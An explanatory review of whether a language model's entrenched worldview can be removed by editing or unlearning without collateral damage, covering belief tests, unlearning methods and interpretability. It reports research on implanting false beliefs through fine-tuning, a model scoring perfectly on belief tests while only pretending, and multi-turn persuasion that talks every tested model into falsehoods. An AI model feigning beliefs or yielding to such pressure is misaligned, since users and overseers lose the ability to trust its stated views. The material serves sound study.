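# Can an Entrenched Worldview Be Removed from a Trained AI Model Without Damaging the Rest?

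## What is a worldview in a model, and what would count as removing it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Besides separate facts, a model can pick up a whole outlook from its training, such as a government's official line, a conspiracy theory, or the attitudes of a hostile character. Researchers have two main kinds of methods for removing unwanted material from a trained model. Model editing changes a small, identified part of the model to change a specific fact it states. Unlearning changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain material. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on small targets, such as one fact or one series of novels. An outlook is a different kind of target because its parts support one another, and it is not obvious what would count as removing it.

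### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have given the true next word a higher probability. After trillions of such steps, the model continues text well. Training gives the model a tendency to continue texts in certain ways, and the weights that produce this tendency also serve other purposes. They contain no entry reading "Paris is the capital of France" that an engineer could look up and delete.

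After this long first stage, called pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further in the same way on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as good answers to users' questions. This is how a model that continues text becomes an assistant. Fine-tuning can also add a belief, shift an attitude or undo the effect of earlier fine-tuning.

A conversation does not change a model's weights. The user's messages stay in the model's input until the conversation ends, and the next conversation starts from the same weights.

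### What it means for a model to believe something

A model believes a claim if it has a stable tendency to answer, reason and act as if the claim were true. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. It is close to what philosophers call interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming it does.

Repeating a claim on request is weak evidence of belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tests of how deep a belief goes. In one example, the researchers trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. To test generality, or whether the belief appears in tasks that only touch on it, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens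 wear out. To test robustness, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue with it over four turns.

The last test examines the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to tell ordinary true statements from ordinary false ones using only these activations. If the probe then classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as true, the false claim resembles genuine knowledge inside the model. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model may not disbelieve an implanted claim even if a probe can distinguish it from true statements, since the odd style of the training texts might leave its own trace in the activations. Some of the facts they implanted, mostly plausible ones, did well on all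 three tests.

A model's worldview may not be a single thing that can be removed. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models have no crisp, checkable beliefs, only something like "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies". The writer told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly, then asked it new questions about honey, of four kinds that earlier researchers had proposed for detecting false beliefs. It scored 100% on all four, better than a copy that the writer had trained on 10,000 documents asserting the same thing. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model believes a claim or is pretending to. The writer reasonably grants that people don't normally tell a model to pretend, and that a pregnancy test is no worse for giving a wrong result when someone tampers with the sample. But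 the problem is harder to dismiss when the goal is removal, because a developer who fine-tunes a model to deny a belief may only be teaching it to play someone who doesn't hold it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer the best evidence that the tendencies hang together, at least in strong models. They took 500 cases in each of three fields: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they put 16 questions to the model. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision and some for a bet. They then supposed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers to a case. For a yes-or-no question *j* they assumed

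log-odds(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · log-odds(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0.

A higher degree of belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely, and the question affects only where the tipping point lies and how sharp it is. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. Predictions were much worse for weaker models, which often needed more certainty before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether this is "really" belief, and they tested one-off yes-or-no questions, which are very different from an ideology. But their results show that the concept of belief is useful for predicting the answers of strong models.

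A belief can be coherent and still give way easily. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs that a model keeps because many of its other beliefs depend on them. They drew on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured beliefs as a web in which giving up a belief near the centre forces far more changes than giving up one at the edge. Centrality differs from certainty, since a person can be quite sure of a fact that no other belief depends on. Sokol and colleagues reasoned that a central belief should survive an argument its holder cannot answer. For example, most people who lose a debate to a flat-Earther still think the Earth is round.

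The researchers chose five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They then tried to talk 16 models out of these claims, eight from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, without offering any evidence against them. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model merely repeats its training data and so knows nothing, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its habits of argument. They counted a model as having given way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted some uncertainty.

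Every model gave way on at least one path. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to break all eight. GPT-4o then described the flat Earth at some length, with a sun circling overhead like a lamp. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the emotional premise and gave in only after philosophical scepticism and comments on how they argued.

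This finding shows that such failures occur, but it is little evidence of how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a single failure as enough. They tested no people under the same script, and they left out political and moral claims, which are what many worldviews consist of. Beliefs that yield this easily in conversation may still be hard to remove, because the pressure never changed the weights and the model began each new conversation by rejecting the falsehood again. Smolin and Wilder found something related when they had two models reason several times about the same case. About half of the variation in the probabilities that a model gave for a case was associated with the line of reasoning it had started on. So part of what a model "believes" at a given moment is specific to the conversation, and removal concerns the part that returns in every conversation.

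### From single beliefs to a worldview

A worldview is a set of beliefs and evaluations that support one another and shape answers on many subjects. Imagine, for example, a model whose training texts included thousands of articles by people convinced that a secret council runs the press. The model believes that the council exists, that it appoints the editors of the large newspapers, that the papers' owners are fronts, and that reporters who lose their jobs had come too close to the truth. When an editor denies all this, the model treats the denial as proof.

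Unlike a wrong baking temperature, the worldview in this example consists of many connected claims, so it also affects answers on subjects unrelated to the press. When asked about a bank failure or a vaccine trial, the model will discount whatever the newspapers reported.

Its claims also support one another. The council explains why the editors behave as they do, and the editors' behaviour is evidence for the council, so if either claim is deleted, the other is a reason to restore it. Claims can support a worldview in this way even when they contradict each other. *ConspirED* (2025), a dataset of conspiracist writing labelled by habits of thought, includes the habit of holding contradictory ideas, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her own death. Both ideas fit the conviction that the official account is a lie, so internal contradictions can't be relied on to undermine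 such an outlook.

An entrenched worldview also has built-in explanations for contrary evidence. Sunstein and Vermeule (2008), in *Conspiracy Theories*, called this quality "self-sealing" because believers may take attempts to refute them as further proof. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, argues that it depends on how a person holds a belief, so the same theory can be self-sealing for one believer and open to revision for another. Someone may think that drug companies have hidden the evidence for acupuncture, and still drop the idea when acupuncture fails to cure their flu. A self-insulated believer would not accept any evidence they might ordinarily meet as counting against the theory. Other philosophers reply that some resistance is reasonable because real conspirators do plant false evidence. Napolitano accepts this and objects only to unlimited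 resistance.

A self-sealing outlook has some protection in a debate, but no obvious protection against fine-tuning, which doesn't work by argument. However, the habit of interpretation may remain after the claims are gone. If a developer removes the belief in the council but leaves the rule that a newspaper's denial is a sign of guilt, the model can still form a very similar belief.

Believing the council theory is also different from knowing about it, and removal should end only the belief. A repaired model should still be able to say what the theory claims, why people find it persuasive and where it goes wrong, because a teacher or a worried relative may ask. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026), which traces such theories through the language that spreads them, points out that people can use many of the same words to endorse, reject, mock or discuss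 a claim. A crude test, such as counting how often a model mentions the council, would therefore tell a developer almost nothing about whether the model still believes the theory.

### Four criteria of success

For the council model, a successful removal would have to meet these conditions:

1. Under direct questions, in any wording or language, the model does not endorse the theory.
2. Nobody can infer the theory from what the model still believes. If it still holds that editors take orders from a hidden body, the council survives in all but name.
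3. The theory stays away after later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning for some other purpose or compressing the weights to save memory.
4. Nothing else suffers. The model knows as much as before about newspapers and real press scandals, reasons as well as before, and can still describe the theory accurately.

If a model meets only the first condition, the belief may only be suppressed. The model no longer expresses it, but someone could still recover it from the weights. Removal means that neither inference from what remains nor light retraining can bring the belief back. In the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) complain that much of the field measures suppression instead of removal. The usual score goes up whenever a model fails to produce the expected answer, so a model that refuses every question on the subject scores very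 well. Paraphrasing the question or asking it in another language often still gets the answer.

The condition about inference leaves open how far the target extends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. The training data cannot settle this, so somebody has to decide. The same difficulty is central to the philosophical critique of model editing.

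Collateral damage, or harm to the rest of the model, is easy to miss because researchers find it only where they think to look. They usually work with a forget set, the examples they want to remove, and a retain set, the examples they want to leave unchanged. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, another LessWrong post, reports that training on false facts made true and false statements in general harder to separate inside the model. Asking only about the implanted facts would not have revealed this.

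### The comparison that is usually missing

The obvious yardstick is a model that never met the material. In the formal definition, *D* is the whole training set, *F* the forget set and *R* = *D* \ *F* everything else. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same texts give different weights, and the definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning requires that the repaired model follow the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on *R*. Approximate unlearning asks only for closeness:

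Dist(repaired model, model retrained on *R*) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some measure of distance, in weights or in behaviour, and τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to meet this standard.

The comparison is useful because a score of zero is often the wrong target. A model retrained without the council articles would still get some questions about the theory right, by guessing or because other texts mention it. A repaired model that gets every question wrong behaves differently from a model that never read the articles, and its failure may be a sign of suppression.

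Researchers can do the retraining for small systems. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trained fresh classifiers on the retain set alone for each of its scenarios. For language models, *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) treats retraining as computationally intractable. Researchers may also lack the texts, since developers often disclose only part of what they trained on, or nothing, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes. Even with full access and unlimited money, there may be no list of the texts that taught a model its worldview. The council articles are easy to find only because they are invented. A government's line can reach a model through news reports, encyclopedia entries and schoolbooks, and partly through what those texts leave out, which nobody can delete from a training set.

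Researchers therefore often build the comparison themselves by teaching a model something new and then trying to remove it. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes TOFU, a widely used test in which researchers fine-tune models on questions and answers about fictional authors. This makes it easy to produce a model that was never trained on the forget set. But the added training itself changes what the model knows, and a recently taught belief may be less entrenched than one absorbed throughout pretraining. Yoon and colleagues would also accept a copy saved before the model was trained on the material, or a smaller-scale retraining study, provided that researchers state what their stand-in does and does not approximate.

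The owner of the council model wants a model that treats the council theory as something that some people believe, and even perfect retraining without the council articles may not produce one. Suppose that the articles also contained accurate reporting, found nowhere else, on who owns which newspaper. Strict unlearning would remove this too, since Yoon and colleagues insist that the model lose any ability that came only from the forget set, but the demand that nothing else suffer requires the model to keep it. Or suppose that other texts in *R* also argue for the council theory. The retrained model might then still have the worldview, and an unlearning method could match that model exactly without removing it.

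## How do editing and unlearning methods work, and how much else do they change?

Methods for removing material from a model differ mainly in where they intervene. The simplest act only on the model's answers. Others act on the activations partway through the model, or on a few blocks of weights that researchers chose in advance. Each method assumes that beliefs are stored in the model in a particular way. When that assumption is wrong, the method leaves some of the target material in place or changes something else.

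### Making an answer less likely

Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set *F*. Write *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives to the answer *y* after the question *x*. In the notation of Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, slightly simplified, the training program changes the weights to minimise

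average over *F* of log *p*(*y* | *x*).

Gradient ascent changes whichever weights affect the unwanted answer most, whatever else those weights do, because its formula doesn't specify where in the model to make changes. The formula also has no lower limit. The logarithm of a shrinking probability keeps falling, so the program keeps changing weights long after the answer has gone. Li and colleagues used gradient ascent on a small Llama model and then asked what a fictional author's parents did for a living. The model wrote the word "always" over and over, yet the usual automatic scores for forgetting were zero, which counts as perfect.

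A common repair, gradient difference, brings in the retain set *R*:

average over *F* of log *p*(*y* | *x*) − λ · average over *R* of log *p*(*y* | *x*).

The added term rewards the model for keeping its good answers, and λ sets its weight. In practice, the forgetting term still tends to dominate training, and general performance drops.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adds a brake instead. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are *p*₀, and minimises

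(2/β) · average over *F* of log(1 + *r*^β), where *r* = *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*).

Differentiating this shows how the brake works. Each example moves the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but its gradient is multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when *r* is 1. If β = 1, it drops to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, and that example then has little further effect on the weights.

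NPO models stay fluent, but they can still state a fact in different words when standard scores suggest it is nearly gone. One of the fictional authors in the TOFU test, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered that she mainly writes in English, even though the probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and a standard measure of word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20.

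Li and colleagues call the cause the squeezing effect. At its last step a model turns a score *z*(*v*) for every possible next word *v* into a probability, and the probabilities have to add up to 1:

*p*(*v*) = exp *z*(*v*) / Σ exp *z*(*w*), with the sum running over all words *w*.

When one word loses probability, the other words together gain the same amount, but it isn't shared equally. If we treat the scores as directly adjustable, one step of gradient ascent against the word *y*, with step size η, lowers its score *z*(*y*) by η(1 − *p*(*y*)) and raises the score of every other word *v* by η*p*(*v*), so the scores of the words that were already likely rise most.

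Suppose we ask the model from the previous section, which believes in a secret council, who appoints the editors of the large newspapers. It gives "the council" a probability of 0.90, "a hidden committee" 0.08 and "the owners" 0.02, treating each answer as one word. If unlearning lowers "the council" to 0.05 and the other two keep their proportions, "a hidden committee" rises to 0.76, so the most likely answer is now a close paraphrase of the one the developer suppressed. The unequal gains would push the paraphrase's probability even higher.

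To check that this happens in real models, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A second model judged that the most probable answers were closest in meaning to the target. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these near-paraphrases more likely. Gradient ascent later made them unlikely as it damaged the model's output in general, but NPO kept them likely to the end. The NPO-trained model's answers stayed much closer in meaning to the removed ones than those of a model retrained without the forget set.

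Their remedy is to suppress the model's most likely alternative answers too. One version spreads the penalty over the most likely next words, and another samples whole confident answers and adds them to the forget set. The gain over NPO on the standard scores is modest. When an 8-billion-weight Llama had to forget 10% of TOFU, the combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.64, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for the retrained model. When it had to forget only 1%, the scores were 0.49, 0.44 and 0.62. The method suits worldview removal in one respect, because the confident alternatives will often be other parts of the same outlook. But the alternatives in the council example also included "the owners", and a method that penalises every likely answer can suppress true answers along with false ones.

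### Scrambling the activity on a topic

Representation misdirection, usually called RMU, leaves the answers alone and goes for the activations. The training program picks a random direction *u* once and for all. It then trains the model so that, whenever the text is about the target topic, the activations at a chosen layer point in that meaningless direction, while on other text they stay where they were. With *h*(*t*) for the activation at word *t*, *h*₀(*t*) for the original model's activation there, and constants *c* and α, it minimises

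average over *F* of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c u*‖² + α · average over *R* of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖².

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A model cannot easily use its stored knowledge of virology when its activations on that topic carry noise. RMU adjusts only early layers, so it relies on the topic being recognisable as it passes through them. Any knowledge in later layers can remain there without its usual input.

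Li and colleagues compared these methods on the model Zephyr-7B using two multiple-choice tests. WMDP covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons or break into computers, and MMLU covers a broad range of school and university subjects. Each question on both tests has four choices, so guessing scores 25%.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 45% | 58% |
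| Gradient difference | 27% | 28% | 43% |
| NPO | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| RMU | 29% | 27% | 55% |
| Li and colleagues' whole-answer method | 26% | 27% | 54% |

All four methods reduce accuracy on the dangerous questions to nearly the level of guessing. But NPO also removed more than 40% of the model's above-chance score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while RMU, which works on activations, removed about 9%. This difference is the best argument for RMU's approach, although later tests on the same kind of model showed that MMLU is a crude measure of damage.

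### Editing the place where a fact sits

Model editors first try to find where a model stores the fact they want to change. A language model passes each word through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running vector for that word. Part of each addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier words, and the rest comes from a block called the MLP. In the MLP, one matrix and a simple nonlinear function turn the running vector into a longer list of numbers, the values of the MLP's neurons. A second matrix, *W*, turns those values into the vector that the MLP adds.

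Editing methods treat this as a lookup. In this view, the pattern of neurons is a key representing something like "Jackie Chan, place of birth", and multiplying it by *W* gives a value that pushes the model towards "Hong Kong". The evidence comes from causal tracing, in which researchers swap or delete activations one layer at a time and measure how much the final answer changes. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 100 well-known entities. It found the strongest early effects in the MLP blocks of the middle layers, at the last word of the entity's name, and disabling MLPs weakened the effect more than disabling attention did.

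If facts sit there, an editor can compute the repair directly. Let the columns of *K* be the keys of the facts to change and the columns of *M* the values they should now produce. Let *K*₀ hold keys of facts to leave alone. The editor looks for a change Δ to *W* that makes (*W* + Δ)*K* as close as possible to *M* and (*W* + Δ)*K*₀ as close as possible to *WK*₀. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

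Δ = (*M* − *WK*) *K*ᵀ (*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹.

The bracket on the left is the gap between the target values and the values the model currently produces. The inverse on the right shrinks the change along directions that the model uses for many other facts. ROME (2022) makes this kind of edit for one fact in one layer, and MEMIT (2023) spreads thousands of edits over several layers. Han and colleagues follow earlier editing work and estimate *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ by sampling 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia.

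AlphaEdit turns the protection of other facts into a strict rule. It passes the change through a matrix *P* chosen so that *PK*₀ = 0, which gives

(*W* + Δ*P*) *K*₀ = *WK*₀.

Every protected key then produces exactly the value it produced before. The directions that the protected keys do not use are called their null space, and all editing takes place inside it. Suppose each key has two numbers, and the second number is 0 in every protected key. A change that depends only on the second number leaves the values for the protected keys the same, but it can still alter the value for a new key such as (3, 4).

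It will also alter the value for (3.1, 3.9) if nobody put that key on the protected list. The guarantee covers the sampled facts, and a random sample of Wikipedia contains few facts closely related to the target. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how edits affect related facts in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. When a footballer changes teams, some linked facts should change too and others, such as nationality, should stay the same. Across five editors on the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, an edit correctly updated 62.5% of the linked facts that should have changed, but it also disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit disturbed the most, at 71.2%.

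The algebra shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose an edit must change the value at the key *k* by an amount *r*, and a neighbour's key is *ak* + *e*, where *e* is at right angles to *k*. The neighbour's value then changes by *ar* + Δ*e*. Unless Δ*e* happens to cancel *ar*, the neighbour's value changes, and it changes more the closer its key is to *k*. Huang and colleagues found this pattern. The clearest warning sign was a crowded neighbourhood, in which many facts worth keeping had similar keys, though they present this as a correlation. Their own method plans the new values for the whole neighbourhood together and skips edits that look too risky, which improved both measures by at least 7%. Crowding is normal for a worldview. The council model holds thousands of true beliefs about newspapers, and many of them presumably have keys close to those of the false ones.

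Editing also works poorly when there is a lot to remove. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used ROME to remove a tenth of the TOFU benchmark, with one edit per question that replaced the answer with the word "dummy". By the benchmark's statistical test, the edited model was hard to distinguish, on the forgotten authors, from a model that had never seen them. No standard unlearning method in the comparison achieved this. But the edited model's score on everything else fell to 0.153, against 0.614 for the model that had never seen those authors. Gradient ascent, a standard unlearning method, scored 0. When ROME was used to install a plausible wrong answer or a polite evasion instead of "dummy", the model often failed to produce any output. WISE, another editing method, kept the general score at about 0.61 but forgot almost nothing.

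### Removing everything about one subject

A worldview is more than a list of separate facts, and the closest thing to one that researchers have tried to edit out is everything a model has learned about a single entity. Han and colleagues use Jackie Chan as their example. The edit should remove the facts that he is an actor, that he was born in Hong Kong and that he starred in *Rush Hour*, so that the model can't produce them however a question is worded. Editing these facts one at a time removes them incompletely, because each edit changes the weights in a different direction and some edits partly undo others.

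Their method takes entries about the person from Wikidata, a public database of facts, turns them into sentences and has a language model paraphrase them. It then keeps the sentences whose keys cover most of the variation in the set. For each one, it looks for a small vector that, when added to the model's activation, makes the model answer that it doesn't know. A penalty keeps the altered activations close together so that they point the same way. A least-squares change of the kind above then writes the result into the weights. Han and colleagues report that a few tens of sentences per entity are enough, and that the method made models forget more thoroughly than earlier unlearning and editing methods did on TOFU and on RWKU, a test of knowledge about real people.

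This is a real advance in editing single facts, and editing a worldview would need something like the consistency penalty. But in the Jackie Chan example, the method relies on a database of what is known about him, and it reads off the key at the last word of his name. When the council model dismisses a vaccine trial because a newspaper reported it, the council's name need not appear in the question or the answer, so a method that works from names would have no place to read the key.

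### Switching off features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find a target that has no name. An autoencoder of this kind is a small extra network that rewrites an activation *h* as a much longer list of numbers *a*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from the list:

*a* = σ(*Eh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Da* + *d*.

*E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *d* are constant vectors, and σ sets most entries to zero. Training minimises ‖*ĥ* − *h*‖² + λ Σ|*aᵢ*|, so the network learns to rebuild the activation accurately from few nonzero entries. Researchers call each entry a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise.

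Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use such features for unlearning. They run the model on texts about the target and on harmless texts from the same field, and count how often each feature is active in each set. They select the features whose counts differ most, then keep only those whose total activity is also several times higher on the target texts. Then they fine-tune the model to reduce those features' activity on target texts, keep activations on harmless texts as they were, and preserve the model's ability to write sensibly about the field. Because the change is in the weights, users can't simply switch it off, as they could with earlier methods that blocked features while the model ran.

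On the biology part of WMDP, this method cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the dangerous questions from 68% to 31%. Accuracy on ordinary school and college biology fell from 77% to 74%, compared with 68% under RMU and 62% under ELM, which trains the model to imitate one without the knowledge. Fluency on the topic fell from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale up to 2, a smaller drop than with RMU or ELM. In cybersecurity, this method was no better at preserving harmless knowledge, since all three left accuracy on ordinary computer science within a point of the original 54%.

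CRISP depends on the target having features of its own. It is at least plausible that expert virology has features separate from those of general biology, but nobody has shown that an outlook such as "official denials are a sign of guilt" has separate features.

### How far the damage reaches

All these scores come from two groups of questions, one on the target and one on subjects in general. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) also tested subjects in between. They extracted 584 topics from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, ranked by similarity, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five multiple-choice questions on each article, producing 352,961 different questions in total. The list for influenza B begins with other influenza viruses, then moves on to viral pneumonia and, a few hundred places later,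 herd immunity and DNA sequencing. After about the 500th place, it reaches database software and lists of films.

With θ for the original model and θ′ for the changed one, the ripple effect at distance *d* is

ripple(*d*) = average, over all topics at distance *d*, of [accuracy of θ − accuracy of θ′].

Rinberg and colleagues plotted accuracy against distance from the target for eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using models that other researchers had already unlearned and released. These curves are much more informative than a single score. Every method lost the most accuracy near the target and less further away. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. Gradient difference and TAR, a method built to resist later tampering, did heavy damage at every distance. Earlier reports on the same models had looked only at MMLU and found little loss.

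Rinberg and colleagues found nearly identical curves for ELM on four base models (Llama 3, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi), and for RMU on the two where they tried it. They conclude that the pattern of damage depends more on the method than on the model. If that holds for the other six methods, a developer could use someone else's tests to predict what a method will do. The damage also depends on when unlearning stops. Accuracy kept falling as unlearning with RMU went on, while with ELM it fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

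Losses close to the target are not always a fault, because someone who wants a model to forget anthrax weapons may be glad if it also becomes vague about anthrax. A bigger problem is that performance fell much less on the nearest neighbours than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and take it as evidence that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the concept behind them. An unlearned model can therefore retain too much knowledge of the target while also losing too much knowledge of related subjects.

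The exact size of these effects is less certain. Wikipedia similarity is a rough guide to how closely topics are related, since Agent Orange has neighbours among both herbicides and punk rock. Paid volunteers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97% of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but only at chance level when both were distant. The right answer is B or C in 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues say this cannot affect their comparisons, because both models see the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change how often a model favours particular letters. A damaged model that defaults to one letter would score higher or lower depending on how often that letter is right.

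Wikipedia is also the wrong map if the model files its knowledge differently. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, give the example of an edit to a political fact that changes an answer about music. Their method, CLaRE, predicts such cases before anyone edits anything. It runs the model once on each fact and records the activation *h* at the last word of the subject's name, in the last of the layers that causal tracing has marked as important. The overlap between two facts is the cosine of the angle between their activations:

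overlap(*i*, *j*) = (*hᵢ* · *hⱼ*) / (‖*hᵢ*‖ ‖*hⱼ*‖).

A value near 1 means that the model represents the two facts in almost the same way, so editing one will probably change the other. Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts and tested this prediction on three models with five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The rank correlation between overlap and the actual shift in the model's answers was 0.70 to 0.92. An older method, which compares how training on each fact would change all the weights, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 and needed far more computation.

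Those correlations probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat. Baser and colleagues picked their 1,000 pairs per model to cover a wide range of shifts, and a random set of pairs, most of which would hardly shift, might give a weaker relation. A shift in probability may also be too small to change the model's answer. Still, this is the most useful tool in this section for removing something large, because it shows which true beliefs need protection before the editing starts. The owner of the council model could compute the overlap between "the council appoints the editors" and every important fact about the press, then put the facts with the most overlap on the protected list. The owner would also learn early if a fact overlapped so much with that claim that no edit could separate the two.

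### Where would the edge of a worldview be?

All of these methods need someone to specify what to remove and what to keep. In the usual tests, the two differ by subject, so a keyword search can separate them. For WMDP biology, the forget set consists of abstracts on expert virology and the retain set of abstracts on general biology. For cybersecurity, the sets came from searches of the code-sharing site GitHub, using phrases such as "network sniffing" for the forget set and "data structures" for the retain set.

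Selecting text by topic cannot isolate the council theory. An article that says the council had a reporter dismissed and one that says the publisher had no money to pay him are about the same people, newspaper and event, and they use most of the same words. They differ in their explanation of why he lost his job. If a developer puts the first article in the forget set and runs gradient ascent, the training mostly makes the model less likely to produce ordinary English and accurate reporting. If the developer runs RMU, the model loses knowledge of newspapers in general, because RMU can only target the topic.

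Pairs of such articles would at least make for a fair test of CRISP, because everything the two have in common would cancel out, leaving only features tied to the conspiratorial reading. This seems the most promising of the existing approaches and would be worth trying. But a model also needs a feature for "someone powerful is hiding this" to follow a detective novel, summarise a fraud trial and explain what the council theory claims. Only some uses of the feature would belong to the worldview, so a developer would have to turn it down in some contexts and keep it in others. CRISP attempts this by turning features down only on target texts, but a model trained that way has learned when to keep the feature turned down, which is close to the definition of suppression.

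The evidence from cases easier than a worldview is discouraging. The TOFU benchmark covers fictional authors, so it contains everything there is to know about them, and the target has an exact boundary. Hossain and Kagal found that editing methods still struggled to confine their effects to that target. Huang and colleagues tested edits that each concerned one fact, with a list of linked facts drawn up in advance, and the editors still disturbed most of the neighbouring facts.

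The usual way of measuring damage is also unreliable for a worldview. RippleBench assumes that side effects fade with distance from a topic, but the council theory affects the model's answers even on distant topics such as banks and vaccines. A change in those answers could be damage or the intended effect of removing the theory, so someone would have to judge each changed answer by its content.

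### How precisely can anyone locate the parts?

If researchers knew what every part of a model does, a developer could in principle find the parts that carry the worldview and change only those. For years the main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it stores each concept as a mixture of neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to try to separate the concepts.

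In 2026 several groups argued that neurons had been readable all along. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's activity can be described as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He offers this as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe.

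A reply published within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per word to keep their predictions almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per word. Even if each neuron has a clear job, a developer would have to go through a great many of them to trace one answer in a large model.

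*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But unrelated facts can still depend on the same neuron. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who removed that neuron to make the model forget the program would also weaken its knowledge of the Gospel's author.

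Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Because a fact isn't stored in one place, treating the model as a lookup table, as editing methods do, is a useful simplification at best. A worldview made of many facts will involve even more neurons, most of which also serve other functions.

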